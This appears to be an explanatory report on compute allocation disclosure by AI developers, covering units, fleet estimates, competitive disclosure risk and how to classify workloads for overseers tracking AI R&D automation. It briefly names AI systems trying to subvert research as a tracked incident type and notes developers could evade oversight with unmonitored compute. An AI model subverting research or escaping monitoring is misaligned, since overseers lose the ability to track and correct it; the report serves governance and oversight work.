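# Normalised and aggregated disclosure of compute use by AI developers

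## What AI developers use compute for, and why overseers ask

Compute is the computing work that AI chips do, or the chip capacity available to do it. Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use it to train new models, run research experiments, run AI agents that write code for their own staff, do safety work and answer customers. A developer's compute allocation is how it divides its compute among these kinds of work over a stated period. Developers rarely publish it, and most of what outsiders know comes from press reports, share prospectuses and estimates. Several proposals call for developers to disclose normalised or aggregated figures instead of full accounts. Normalised figures give a share or ratio without the absolute amount, while aggregates give a total or average over several workloads, periods or companies.

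Interest in how developers divide their compute among uses is fairly recent. In *Please Report Your Compute*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, asked machine-learning researchers to state how much compute they used, partly so that others could tell how much progress came from scale and how much from new algorithms. Newer proposals cover the breakdown inside a company. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (VCAD), wants developers to report regularly how they use their compute and third-party auditors to check the reports. Some of the interest comes from developers themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes compute allocation among three measurements that would let the public follow its progress, along with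 how much of its research AI performs and how well people oversee its AI agents.

### Units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Researchers measure the computation used in a training run in FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4o took between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, which is closer to what a developer schedules and pays for.

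To get from one to the other, one needs to know how fast the chip is and how much of that speed the job really uses. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this relation as a step towards estimating costs:

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

The Nvidia H100, the common reference chip, has a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that a job achieves, and Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pre-training. At 30% utilisation, each chip performs about 1.07 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 9.4 million GPU-hours, or 39 days on 10,000 chips. At 15%, the same run needs twice as many GPU-hours but the same number of FLOP.

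Experiments tend to run at lower utilisation than a final training run, because jobs crash, wait for each other and need debugging. A breakdown of compute use therefore depends on whether it is measured in GPU-hours or FLOP. Suppose a developer gives the training run and the experiments equal GPU-hours, at 30% and 15% utilisation respectively. The training run then accounts for half of the GPU-hours but two thirds of the FLOP. Both figures are correct, but a reader who does not know the unit can be badly misled.

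Chip-hours are also hard to compare because chips differ in capacity. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and GPUs from both Nvidia and AMD. The usual remedy is to convert each chip into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives OpenAI about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million, compared with 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. OpenAI's own figures are in electrical power, which grew a bit less than tenfold over two years, from about 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts. In H100-equivalents the growth was roughly seventeenfold, presumably because newer chips do more work per watt.

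### Where the compute goes

Pre-training is the first and often the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. It can occupy a huge number of chips for months. Epoch AI assumed that the run behind GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Those ranges imply between 86 million and 396 million GPU-hours.

Developers follow pre-training with mid-training, which usually continues training on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of data, and then post-training, which turns the result into a usable product. In reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training, the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Generating those attempts is a form of inference, the ordinary running of a model to produce output. A large part of the chips'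 work in this training is therefore inference, and developers may count it under different categories.

Developers use much of their R&D compute for work other than the final training runs of released models. Before committing to a final run, they try ideas at smaller scales, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The last two are much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The estimates depend on assumed chip prices and utilisation, and the OpenAI figure is based on investor documents from September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter of that year. One model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's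 training total. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, or somewhat more if their research costs are also removed from R&D compute spending. Despite these uncertainties, the estimates put final training runs at a minority of R&D compute spending in all three companies.

Evaluation means testing a model's abilities and its tendency to misbehave, during development and before release. It, too, uses compute mostly for inference.

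Internal inference is the running of models for the developer's own work, such as coding and research agents. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, whose participants included staff from leading developers. It found that developers often use new models for their own research before releasing them. One employee described using internal AI tools to make around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research and development took about 12% of its AI R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. That category may not match internal inference,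 because agents can also launch experiments, and the estimate covers only one week.

Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute in the same week. Safety work can include both research into making models behave as their developers intend and the classifiers that check customer traffic for misuse. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes slowing AI development by moving compute to other uses, separates these two categories and counts research that improves both safety and capabilities as capabilities R&D. A developer with a broader definition of safety work would report a larger safety share for the same work.

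External inference is the running of models to serve customers, through a website, an application or a programming interface. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on it in 2024, against $5 billion on R&D compute, and later estimated that the two were roughly equal in 2025. At Anthropic, the share spent on external inference appears to have fallen. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) draws on the company's S-1, the document that a company files before selling shares to the American public. Serving customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute costs in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44% a year earlier, even though revenue had grown fourteenfold. Most of the rest is reported under a single R&D heading that covers training, research and the company's own use of its Claude models, so the filing does not show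 how much went to internal inference.

Dean and Larsen count as idle any spare chips held to replace failed ones, chips that are down, and new racks that have not started up. Their illustrative disclosure, which uses invented figures, assigns 64% of capacity to capabilities R&D, 19% to serving customers, 7% to idle capacity, 4% to misuse classifiers, 4% to other R&D, and 2% to customer traffic that later feeds into training. A disclosure must include idle chips to account for the whole fleet. Lifland points out that a developer could evade almost any restriction on AI research by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody effectively monitors.

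### Why an overseer would want the breakdown

An overseer is an independent auditor, evaluator or public authority that monitors a developer. Its main reason to care about compute allocation is AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to carry out parts of AI research and development.

Toner and colleagues are concerned for two reasons. As AI systems do more of the research, people may understand and control less of it. And if the research speeds up, researchers, executives and officials have less time to notice a dangerous capability and respond to it. The worst case for an overseer is a large acceleration inside a company, with few outward signs until the resulting systems begin to act in the world. The workshop participants disagreed widely about how likely this is. Some expected each round of automation to speed up the next, while others expected progress to level off, and Toner and colleagues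 doubt that new data alone would resolve the disagreement. Participants broadly agreed, though, that the extreme scenarios are possible and deserve preparation now.

Most of the existing evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. Benchmarks can give early warning, because a system must be able to do a task before a company can hand the task over to it. But a benchmark score is weak evidence of whether the company has done so. Compute allocation is evidence of actual use, because research agents run on chips. If agents take over a growing part of the work, the chips they use should appear somewhere in the accounts, though only after the agents have started work.

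Internal inference can rise simply because a company is growing, so it helps to compare it with external inference. Suppose a developer devotes 10,000 H100-equivalents to internal inference and 80,000 to external inference. If the figures a year later are 20,000 and 160,000, the ratio is still one to eight, and the simplest explanation is a larger business with more staff and customers. If they are instead 40,000 and 100,000, the ratio has risen to two to five, which growth in the customer business cannot explain. The way the company works has changed, and one obvious possible reason is that AI agents are doing more research.

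The ratio is only a candidate measure. A more efficient model could serve the same customers with half the compute, which would double the ratio without any agent doing more research. Scarcity also distorts the comparison. Anthropic says in its filing that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more customer demand than it can meet. At such a company, external inference depends on how much capacity management allocates to customers, so the ratio changes whenever that allocation does.

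### Metric 12: distribution of compute usage

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed statement of this idea. The paper, written largely by researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, proposes fourteen metrics for tracking how far AI research has become automated and the consequences. Metric 12, the distribution of compute usage, measures how much compute, in FLOP, a leading developer uses for pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experimentation, internal inference and external deployment.

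The metric is meant for the comparison just described. Chan and colleagues argue that a shift towards internal inference, especially relative to external deployment, could suggest more automation, and that looking at the two together could help to distinguish automation from company growth. They do not say how large a shift would be alarming. They also recommend reading the metric alongside others, such as the capital share of AI R&D spending, which is compute costs as a percentage of a developer's total R&D spending. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) contains a similar idea, which is to compare inference spending on models used for AI R&D with the salaries of human researchers.

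Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of Metric 12 as moderate to high. Developers probably track compute closely already, because they have to control costs and because a pre-training run takes months of planning and reserved hardware. Sorting the work into categories is harder. Developers could use one tool to tag the jobs that staff submit to a cluster and another to tag the logs of internal agents and chats. Outsiders can try to estimate compute use from reported spending, as Epoch AI did for OpenAI, but the results are less detailed. Epoch AI could not confidently separate OpenAI's training from its research, so it put both into one $5 billion total, which lacks the breakdown that an overseer interested in automation needs.

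Chan and colleagues note several limitations, including that efficiency gains, market conditions and investor demands can change how developers allocate compute for reasons unrelated to automation. Developers also organise their research differently, so two companies may put the same activity under different headings, and their figures may not be comparable. Because developers would collect the data themselves, outsiders may find the data hard to verify. A company that feared government intervention would have a motive to understate its automation.

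Chan and colleagues rate the sensitivity of compute data "High" because it exposes a developer's absolute resources relative to its competitors and the productivity of its R&D. They note that many leading developers stopped disclosing pre-training compute in 2024, although the European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure for the systems it covers. They rate the capital share only "Moderate" because it shows the basic structure of spending without directly exposing capabilities or techniques.

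Because of that rating, Chan and colleagues advise companies to track the distribution of compute and third parties to estimate it from public sources. They advise governments to build systems for confidential reporting, potentially as industry-wide aggregates. Metric 12 is one of four metrics they consider promising for this, along with the capital share, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI systems try to subvert research. They do not specify what an industry-wide aggregate of compute use would contain. This matters because an average over five developers could hide a jump in one developer's internal inference.

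Disclosure has to give an overseer enough detail to notice such a jump without revealing to competitors the size, timing or method of the next training run. One option is to normalise the figures, so that the developer publishes shares, ratios or growth from a starting value but withholds the amounts. Another is to aggregate them, so that a reader sees a total or an average over several months or several companies but no single project. The third option is to tier disclosure, with ranges for the public and exact figures for an auditor or a government office that has agreed to keep them confidential.

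## What a compute breakdown can reveal to a competitor

A competitor would combine a published compute breakdown with everything else it knows about the company. Disclosure risk is the chance that a reader can work out a protected fact from published figures and other knowledge. Statistical agencies have formal rules for limiting this risk when they publish tables about firms and households. For an AI developer, the other knowledge includes estimates of its chip fleet, its press statements, its cloud providers' filings and what its former employees remember. If a developer reports that 35% of its compute went to pre-training, that figure reveals little on its own, but a reader who also knows the size of the fleet can convert it into a number of chips.

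### What a developer may want to protect

Total capacity limits everything else a developer can do. The rivals best placed to use a developer's capacity figure are the other large developers, who compete for the same chips, data centres and investors. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that OpenAI has already used such a figure, telling its investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025, roughly three quarters of OpenAI's own. But a rival that learns the figure cannot quickly build enough to match it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) gives a timeline of four to five years for Meta's planned Hyperion data centre, and two years for an expansion in Abilene, Texas, that its builder is completing in phases.

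A rival can respond much faster to the size of the next pre-training run, because it can reassign chips it already has. Only a developer with a comparable fleet of chips can do this, so knowing the size of the run matters mainly to the few largest companies. The size also gives some indication of how capable the next model will be.

The start and end dates are useful even to small competitors. After pre-training, a developer still has to do post-training and evaluation, so a rival who knows when pre-training ended can reasonably guess the launch date. The rival could then bring forward its own release, or sign customers to long contracts before the new model appears.

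The split of compute between training methods is most valuable to developers who are behind. If a leading developer moved a large part of its compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, others would infer that its experiments had favoured reinforcement learning, and could skip some of those experiments themselves. Final training runs take a minority of R&D compute at the companies Denain and Wu studied, so a developer with few chips could save a lot of compute by avoiding approaches that had already failed for others.

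Research productivity is the progress a developer gets from a given amount of compute. If two models perform equally well and one took half the compute to train, its developer probably has better methods, and rivals then know to look for them. Investors and recruiters would also want to know this.

Recruiters could also use a very detailed breakdown to find unhappy researchers. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, a prominent researcher whose return to Google in 2024 cost the company $2.7 billion, told one of his teams less than two years later that Google had cut its compute in favour of another project. Shortly afterwards, he left for OpenAI. A breakdown by project might expose a dispute like this, though company-wide shares of compute would not.

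### Inferring a training run from weekly shares

A hypothetical developer publishes the weekly share of its GPU-hours that goes to each kind of work. Pre-training's share is close to zero for months, then jumps to 35%, stays there for 90 days and drops back. The developer has never stated its total capacity, but an outside analyst estimates it at 500,000 H100-equivalents.

The run therefore occupied 35% of 500,000, or 175,000 H100-equivalents. Ninety days is about 7.78 million seconds. The analyst assumes a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, which is close to the H100's 16-bit peak, and 40% utilisation:

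175,000 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.40 × 7.78 million seconds ≈ 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP

This is more than ten times the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o. The analyst can see the jump in the first weekly report, before the run finishes, and each further week at 35% adds about 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Anyone can read the run's start and end dates from the series to within a week, without an estimate of the fleet.

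The amount of computation is less certain than the dates. At 15% utilisation, the bottom of Denain and Wu's range, the same run comes to only 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The fleet estimate could also be wrong. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Anthropic's fleet extends from 29% below the central estimate to 44% above it. A similar range here would put the run between 3.9 and 7.9 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

The estimate also depends on the number format, because an H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. If the developer trained in 8-bit arithmetic and still reached 40% utilisation, the run would have used about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. Even if all these errors were in the same direction, the first estimate would be off by less than a factor of four. That may be accurate enough for a competitor trying to tell a routine update from a much larger model.

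If the developer instead publishes only a quarterly figure for capabilities R&D, that figure combines pre-training with experiments, data generation and the internal inference that supports them. At the 64% in Dean and Larsen's invented disclosure, capabilities R&D would use 320,000 H100-equivalents of the same fleet for about 91 days, or roughly 10^27 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The run cannot have used more than that during the quarter, but it could have used far less, and a quarter of experiments with no large run could produce the same 64%. A competitor would also not know the run's dates, and a run that fell across two quarters could have used up to twice as much.

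A determined rival can narrow this down a little. On the same assumptions, 64% of the fleet would perform about 4 × 10^27 FLOP over a full year. Applying Denain and Wu's shares for final training runs, about 10% to 23%, would give 3.9 to 9.1 × 10^26 FLOP for the year's final runs, a range that includes the true figure in the example. But this is a rough guess from three companies' spending, it covers all of the year's released models together, and it gives no dates. The merged figure adds very little disclosure risk, because a rival could make nearly the same guess without any disclosure by assuming that R&D takes between half and two thirds of the fleet, as outside evidence suggests for OpenAI and Anthropic.

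Merging works less well over short periods if the total changes. Dean and Larsen suggest a public report every two weeks. If the new run replaces experiments, capabilities R&D stays at 64% and nobody outside notices. If the developer takes chips away from customers for the run, the figure might jump from 45% to 64%, and a reader could infer that 95,000 H100-equivalents had been reassigned in a particular fortnight. The reader would not know that the chips were now being used for pre-training, but would have an obvious reason to suspect it.

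The overseer loses information as well. The merged category includes the internal inference of research agents, so a large increase in their work could go unnoticed if pre-training fell by the same amount.

### How outsiders estimate the total

The weekly shares in the example are dangerous only because the analyst has an estimate of the fleet's size. Such estimates exist for the largest developers. Epoch AI's AI Chip Users explorer, launched in September 2026, estimates the capacity that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) each have available for research, training and inference. This differs from the capacity each company owns, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, while Google and Meta use many of theirs for other purposes.

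Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) converts chips to H100-equivalents using their peak 8-bit performance, so a Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI usually starts from electrical power, cloud spending or what the parent company owns. It gives each uncertain input a range of plausible values, draws from those ranges many times and calculates a fleet size for each draw. The median is its central estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles form the 90% interval.

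| Developer | Estimate for end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's fleet and an assumed share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's memo and data centre estimates |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's fleet and an assumed share |
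| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Company statements about its data centres |

The SpaceXAI estimate comes from the documentation. Epoch AI gave a slightly lower figure, 615,000, when it launched the explorer.

OpenAI is the easiest case because it published its power capacity for the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI converts the power into chips using the mix of models that Nvidia sold in each period, allowing for the time between sale and installation. It checks the result against OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025, which implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents. The two methods agree well for 2025 but less well for 2024, when power implies 384,000 H100-equivalents and spending implies 506,000.

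The evidence on Anthropic's compute conflicts. OpenAI's memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about three quarters of its own, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute in 2025. Scaling OpenAI's fleet by spending alone would give Anthropic about 730,000 H100-equivalents, below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its Amazon and Google chips. Epoch AI relies mainly on the memo but allows for a large error, since OpenAI had an interest in how its competitor appeared. Its estimate has some support from known data centres, including an Indiana campus that Amazon reportedly built for Anthropic, which had about 470,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

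The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the weakest. Epoch AI starts with about 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned, assumes that 69% were running, and assigns 46% of those to DeepMind. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but DeepMind's share of each half is largely guesswork. Meta's estimate is uncertain because Epoch AI has to guess how compute is split between the AI lab and the systems that recommend posts and advertisements, and it describes its choice of range for that split as "vibe-sy".

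Epoch AI does not model how busy the chips are, either. Its figures measure available capacity, including chips that are sometimes idle.

Competitors probably know more about each other's compute than Epoch AI does. They hire each other's staff, and some rent computing capacity to others. Anthropic rents chips from Google, which owns DeepMind, and since May 2026 it has rented all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI. Google and SpaceX can therefore work out part of Anthropic's capacity from their own invoices.

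An outsider can learn little from this about how a developer divides its fleet, beyond a rough split between R&D and inference. For the largest developers, total capacity is already fairly well known and changes slowly, but allocation is poorly known and a rival can react to it within weeks. The shares in a breakdown are therefore more sensitive than they look, even without absolute amounts.

### What developers have disclosed since 2024

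Many leading developers stopped disclosing pre-training compute in 2024, as Chan and colleagues observed. Since then, companies have said a good deal about capacity and spending but much less about individual training runs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on the training compute of closed models is limited after early 2025. Meta, a partial exception, disclosed that it used 32,000 H100s to train Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released, but the number of chips alone does not give the amount of computation.

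Some capacity figures are very precise. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 chips, two recent Nvidia models, at SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre. These numbers come from a September 2026 post by Elon Musk. SpaceX's June prospectus had already given a total of 220,000 chips for an earlier stage. Anthropic's share offering documents are less specific. Tom's Hardware found the company's total compute costs in them, but no percentages for each chip type and no figure in gigawatts.

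OpenAI published its total power capacity and Musk announced his company's chip counts, even though total capacity is part of the reason Chan and colleagues rate compute data as highly sensitive. Companies that need to raise money have a motive to show that they are large, so they may not keep their total capacity secret when it is impressive.

OpenAI has also released a measure of research progress. According to thezvi's *AI #196* (2026), a weekly newsletter on AI, the company shared how the perplexity of its pre-training had improved over time, called on other developers to do the same and proposed it as a measure for pacing AI development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Perplexity and compute figures are each fairly safe to disclose separately, but a competitor that also knew the compute behind each point could estimate how much of the improvement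 came from better methods, and therefore how productive the company's research was.

### The case for secrecy and the replies

The commercial case against detailed disclosure is that it shows competitors some of what developers have spent heavily to learn. Developers have made the same objection to AB 2013, a California law that took effect in January 2026 and requires them to post a high-level summary of the datasets behind their public generative AI systems. According to Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), industry groups and developers fear that overly detailed summaries would let competitors reverse-engineer their training strategies. The law partly accommodates this concern by letting developers give the number of data points in general ranges. A compute share reveals less than a list of datasets because competitors cannot train a model on it, but a series of shares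 broken down by training method raises a similar problem.

A weekly series could also help thieves by showing when a developer is about to finish an expensive new model. It might reveal that a developer has valuable research it hasn't yet used. Lifland, who supports compute disclosure, warns that if developers delay training runs but keep improving their algorithms, they will build up unused progress that China could steal or that could spread to others. A breakdown wouldn't contain those algorithms, but heavy use of compute for experiments with no large training run would suggest that they exist.

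Disclosure could help others develop AI faster, which is the most awkward objection for people who worry about the speed of development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. It calls following closely "drafting", as in cycling. Followers can train on the leaders' models, reuse efficiency gains that the leaders have already proven, steal secrets or read blog posts about promising techniques.

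A compute breakdown would probably add little to these sources. China is short of chips, so its developers would gain more from evidence that a leading company had moved its compute to a method that needs fewer chips than from news that an American company had begun an enormous pre-training run. This is a reason to be careful about disclosing the split between training methods, but a much weaker reason to hide the share of compute used for serving customers or for safety work.

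One reply to the case for secrecy is that outsiders can already estimate much of what developers want to hide. This reply works well for total capacity but poorly for the dates of a training run or the balance between methods, because Epoch AI's estimates include neither.

Another reply is that old plans lose their value. If a fleet quadruples every year, as OpenAI's roughly did in 2024 and 2025, a run that took 35% of it would take about 9% a year later. Customers would probably be using the finished model by then. If ChinaTalk's estimate is right, delaying disclosure by more than seven months would also mean that Chinese developers had mostly caught up with the work before they read about it. However, knowledge of efficient methods may stay useful for longer, and a long delay would deprive an overseer of early warning.

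Secrecy also hides risks from people outside the company who might need to respond to them. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) argues that more openness about the science and capabilities of AI would let outside experts study trends and help governments respond. It presents this as a return to older norms, noting that OpenAI published GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in 2020, and that in 2022 Google published detailed scaling laws, which relate a model's abilities to its compute, data and design. Leading companies therefore once disclosed much more than a compute share would reveal, though they had far less AI revenue to protect at the time.

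Most of the objections concern what competitors can read, so they are weaker against confidential reporting. Lifland would like the public to see the allocations, but the part he considers necessary is verification by an auditor. An auditor could receive weekly pre-training figures while the public sees a quarterly total. Developers would then have to trust the auditor, which might hold several competitors' training schedules and would become an attractive target for theft.

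## Sorting compute into categories

Before a developer publishes the share of compute it uses for a category of work, it must decide which chips to count in the total and which category each job belongs in. The percentages depend heavily on these decisions. In Dean and Larsen's invented disclosure, 4% of capacity goes to R&D that does not improve capabilities. The same work is 4.3% of capacity in use, which excludes idle chips, and 5.9% of R&D. If the company also counts its misuse classifiers as safety work and adds them to the R&D total, the safety share rises to 11%. Anthropic's 6% estimate for its own safety work depends on similar choices.

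### Logging each workload

Dean and Larsen propose that each company keep a database of all the compute it uses. Each entry would give a workload's GPU-hours, chip type and time window, plus details that depend on the kind of workload.

| Workload | Who is responsible | Model and data | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | Owner of the job | Code and datasets | Jobs and agents it started, and any agent that started it |
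| External inference | Customer's API key or login | Model, number of tokens, transcript if kept | Whether it feeds into training |
| Internal inference | API key | Model, number of tokens, transcript if kept | Whether it feeds into training, and any AI R&D jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner of the monitor | Model, number of tokens, transcript if the company keeps the input | The workloads it monitors |

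Some customers have zero data retention, which means that the developer does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. The developer must classify these customers' work from the account, the model and the number of tokens, which are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. An API key, a code that software sends with each request, identifies the account.

The links matter most for tracking AI R&D automation. An agent may use very few chips itself but launch an experiment that occupies thousands. Without a link between the two entries, the log would show a little internal inference and a large R&D job, with no sign that an AI system had started the job. The links also let the company add up all the compute used by the jobs its agents launch.

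Jobs also differ enormously in size. In Dean and Larsen's made-up sample log, one training job uses 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, while a customer's 41 million tokens use 310 GPU-hours on Google's TPUs. If real logs are similar, a few large jobs will largely determine the R&D shares. People could classify those jobs by hand and leave the many small entries to an AI classifier.

### Converting chips to a common unit

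Dean and Larsen would have companies convert their GPU-hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalents and publish the conversion ratios. Choosing the ratios is hard because a chip may be much better at one kind of work than another.

Nvidia's H200, for example, has the same peak speed as the H100 but reads its memory about 43% faster. Memory speed matters a lot for serving customers, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly as it generates an answer. Suppose a developer trains on 100,000 H100s and serves customers on 100,000 H200s. Serving customers accounts for 50% of its compute if it converts the chips by peak speed, and 59% if it converts them by memory speed.

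American export law uses a different unit, "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a Commerce Department rule of 19 November 2026 on giving companies from China and certain other countries remote access to advanced chips. Suppliers need a licence if the aggregate total processing performance, across one data centre or several linked ones, is above 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

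In this unit, the H100 scores the same in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, because the doubled speed cancels out the halved number of bits. A company therefore could not change its shares by switching between the two formats. But the unit still ignores memory, so the H100 and H200 would get the same score.

More specialised hardware will make conversion harder. Companies such as Etched and Taalas are designing chips with a particular kind of model built into the silicon, and a developer could not easily move these chips from serving customers to running experiments. No single ratio describes a chip that is excellent at one job and useless for another. If a company publishes its ratios, readers can at least see when it changes them, though they cannot work out how much difference a change made without the company's chip counts.

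### The categories and an example

Dean and Larsen would then use both AI and humans to separate capabilities work from everything else. They count compute as capabilities work if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even if it also improves safety. That includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports any of these.

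Their first invented disclosure resembles one from a company developing AI at full speed. The second shows the same company after it has moved compute away from capabilities, as they recommend.

| Category | Contents | Full speed | After the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Running models through an API, website or desktop application | 19% | 51% |
| Customer traffic used in training | Traffic that the company trains on, directly or after paraphrasing it | 2% | 1% |
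| Safeguard classifiers | Monitors that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | All R&D outside the next category | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | R&D with minimal effects on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | Chips that are off or not in use | 7% | 7% |

Dean and Larsen add the customer traffic used in training to capabilities R&D, so the capabilities total falls from 66% to 20%.

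The table has no row for internal inference. Dean and Larsen define internal inference as evaluations, internal coding agents and the attempts that models make during reinforcement learning, but they divide it between capabilities and safety. A reader of the example therefore could not compare internal with external inference, as Chan and colleagues recommend for detecting AI R&D automation. The log contains the data for this comparison, so the company would only need to publish one more figure.

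Small categories are also very sensitive to classification errors. Suppose the classifier wrongly labels 2% of capabilities R&D as non-capabilities R&D. The capabilities figure falls by 1.3 percentage points, from 64% to 62.7%, but the non-capabilities figure rises from 4% to 5.3%, an increase of about a third. Mislabelling 2% of non-capabilities R&D as capabilities R&D would shift less than a tenth of a percentage point. Random errors will therefore tend to make a company's safety work look larger than it is.

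### Hard cases

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model. Suppose a team looking for signs of deception finds that some of the training data confuses the model. The training team removes the data, and the next model is more capable. Dean and Larsen would seem to count the project as capabilities R&D because it improved capabilities. But their definition of non-capabilities R&D allows minimal effects, and they say the exact boundary matters little as long as a company cannot use compute outside the capabilities category to make large capability gains. A project with a small benefit is therefore hard to classify. The benefit may also appear months after the company has published its report, so the company would have to classify the work by its expected benefits or correct old figures.

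Evaluations and reinforcement learning both require tasks and a way to grade the answers. The sample log includes a job of 12,400 GPU-hours whose code file is named for evaluations and whose dataset is named for reinforcement-learning environments. A reader could not classify the job from those names alone. If the developer later reuses the tasks for training, the training run will have its own entry under capabilities R&D, and the original test can reasonably keep its category. If the developer trains on the answers the model gave during the test, the test has produced training data and belongs under capabilities R&D. A test also belongs there if researchers use it to choose between two training methods, even if they never train on its tasks.

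GPU-hours spent serving customers can also produce training data. Giving customer traffic its own category stops a company from hiding the production of training data under customer service. But a company might decide in July to train on conversations from March that it had already reported as ordinary service. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that also published Lifland's post, would avoid this by having companies agree not to train on customer data at all. That is a much bigger demand than asking them to report it.

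Rollouts, the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, are a similar case. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Lennart Heim, who researches compute and AI policy, predicts that the distinction between training and deployment will become less clear. His example is AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go partly by playing against itself, so it was being used and trained at the same time.

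The ratio of internal to external inference can depend heavily on whether a company counts rollouts as internal inference. Suppose it uses 10,000 H100-equivalents for its coding and research agents, 30,000 for rollouts and 80,000 for customers. The ratio is one to eight without the rollouts and one to two with them. If the company moved compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, the second ratio would rise even if its agents did no more research. Rollouts therefore need a separate line, at least in the version that an overseer receives.

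A company's total should include the chips it rents, because it uses them. Finding them all may take work. Hindustan Times reports that San Francisco Compute, which vets data centres and rents out their capacity to AI companies of all sizes, found servers in what appeared to be a converted chicken coop in rural America. A disclosure that covered only the largest data centres would miss chips rented from smaller ones. The owner of the chips also needs to leave them out of its own figures. If Google and Anthropic both included the chips that Google rents to Anthropic, an industry total would count them twice.

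It is less clear whether to count chips that a partner operates. Suppose a developer uses 60,000 H100-equivalents for R&D and 40,000 to serve customers, while a cloud company uses another 50,000 to offer the developer's models to its own customers. R&D accounts for 60% of the developer's compute without the partner's chips and 40% with them. Either choice is defensible, but a developer that switched from the first to the second between reports would appear to have cut R&D's share of its compute by a third.

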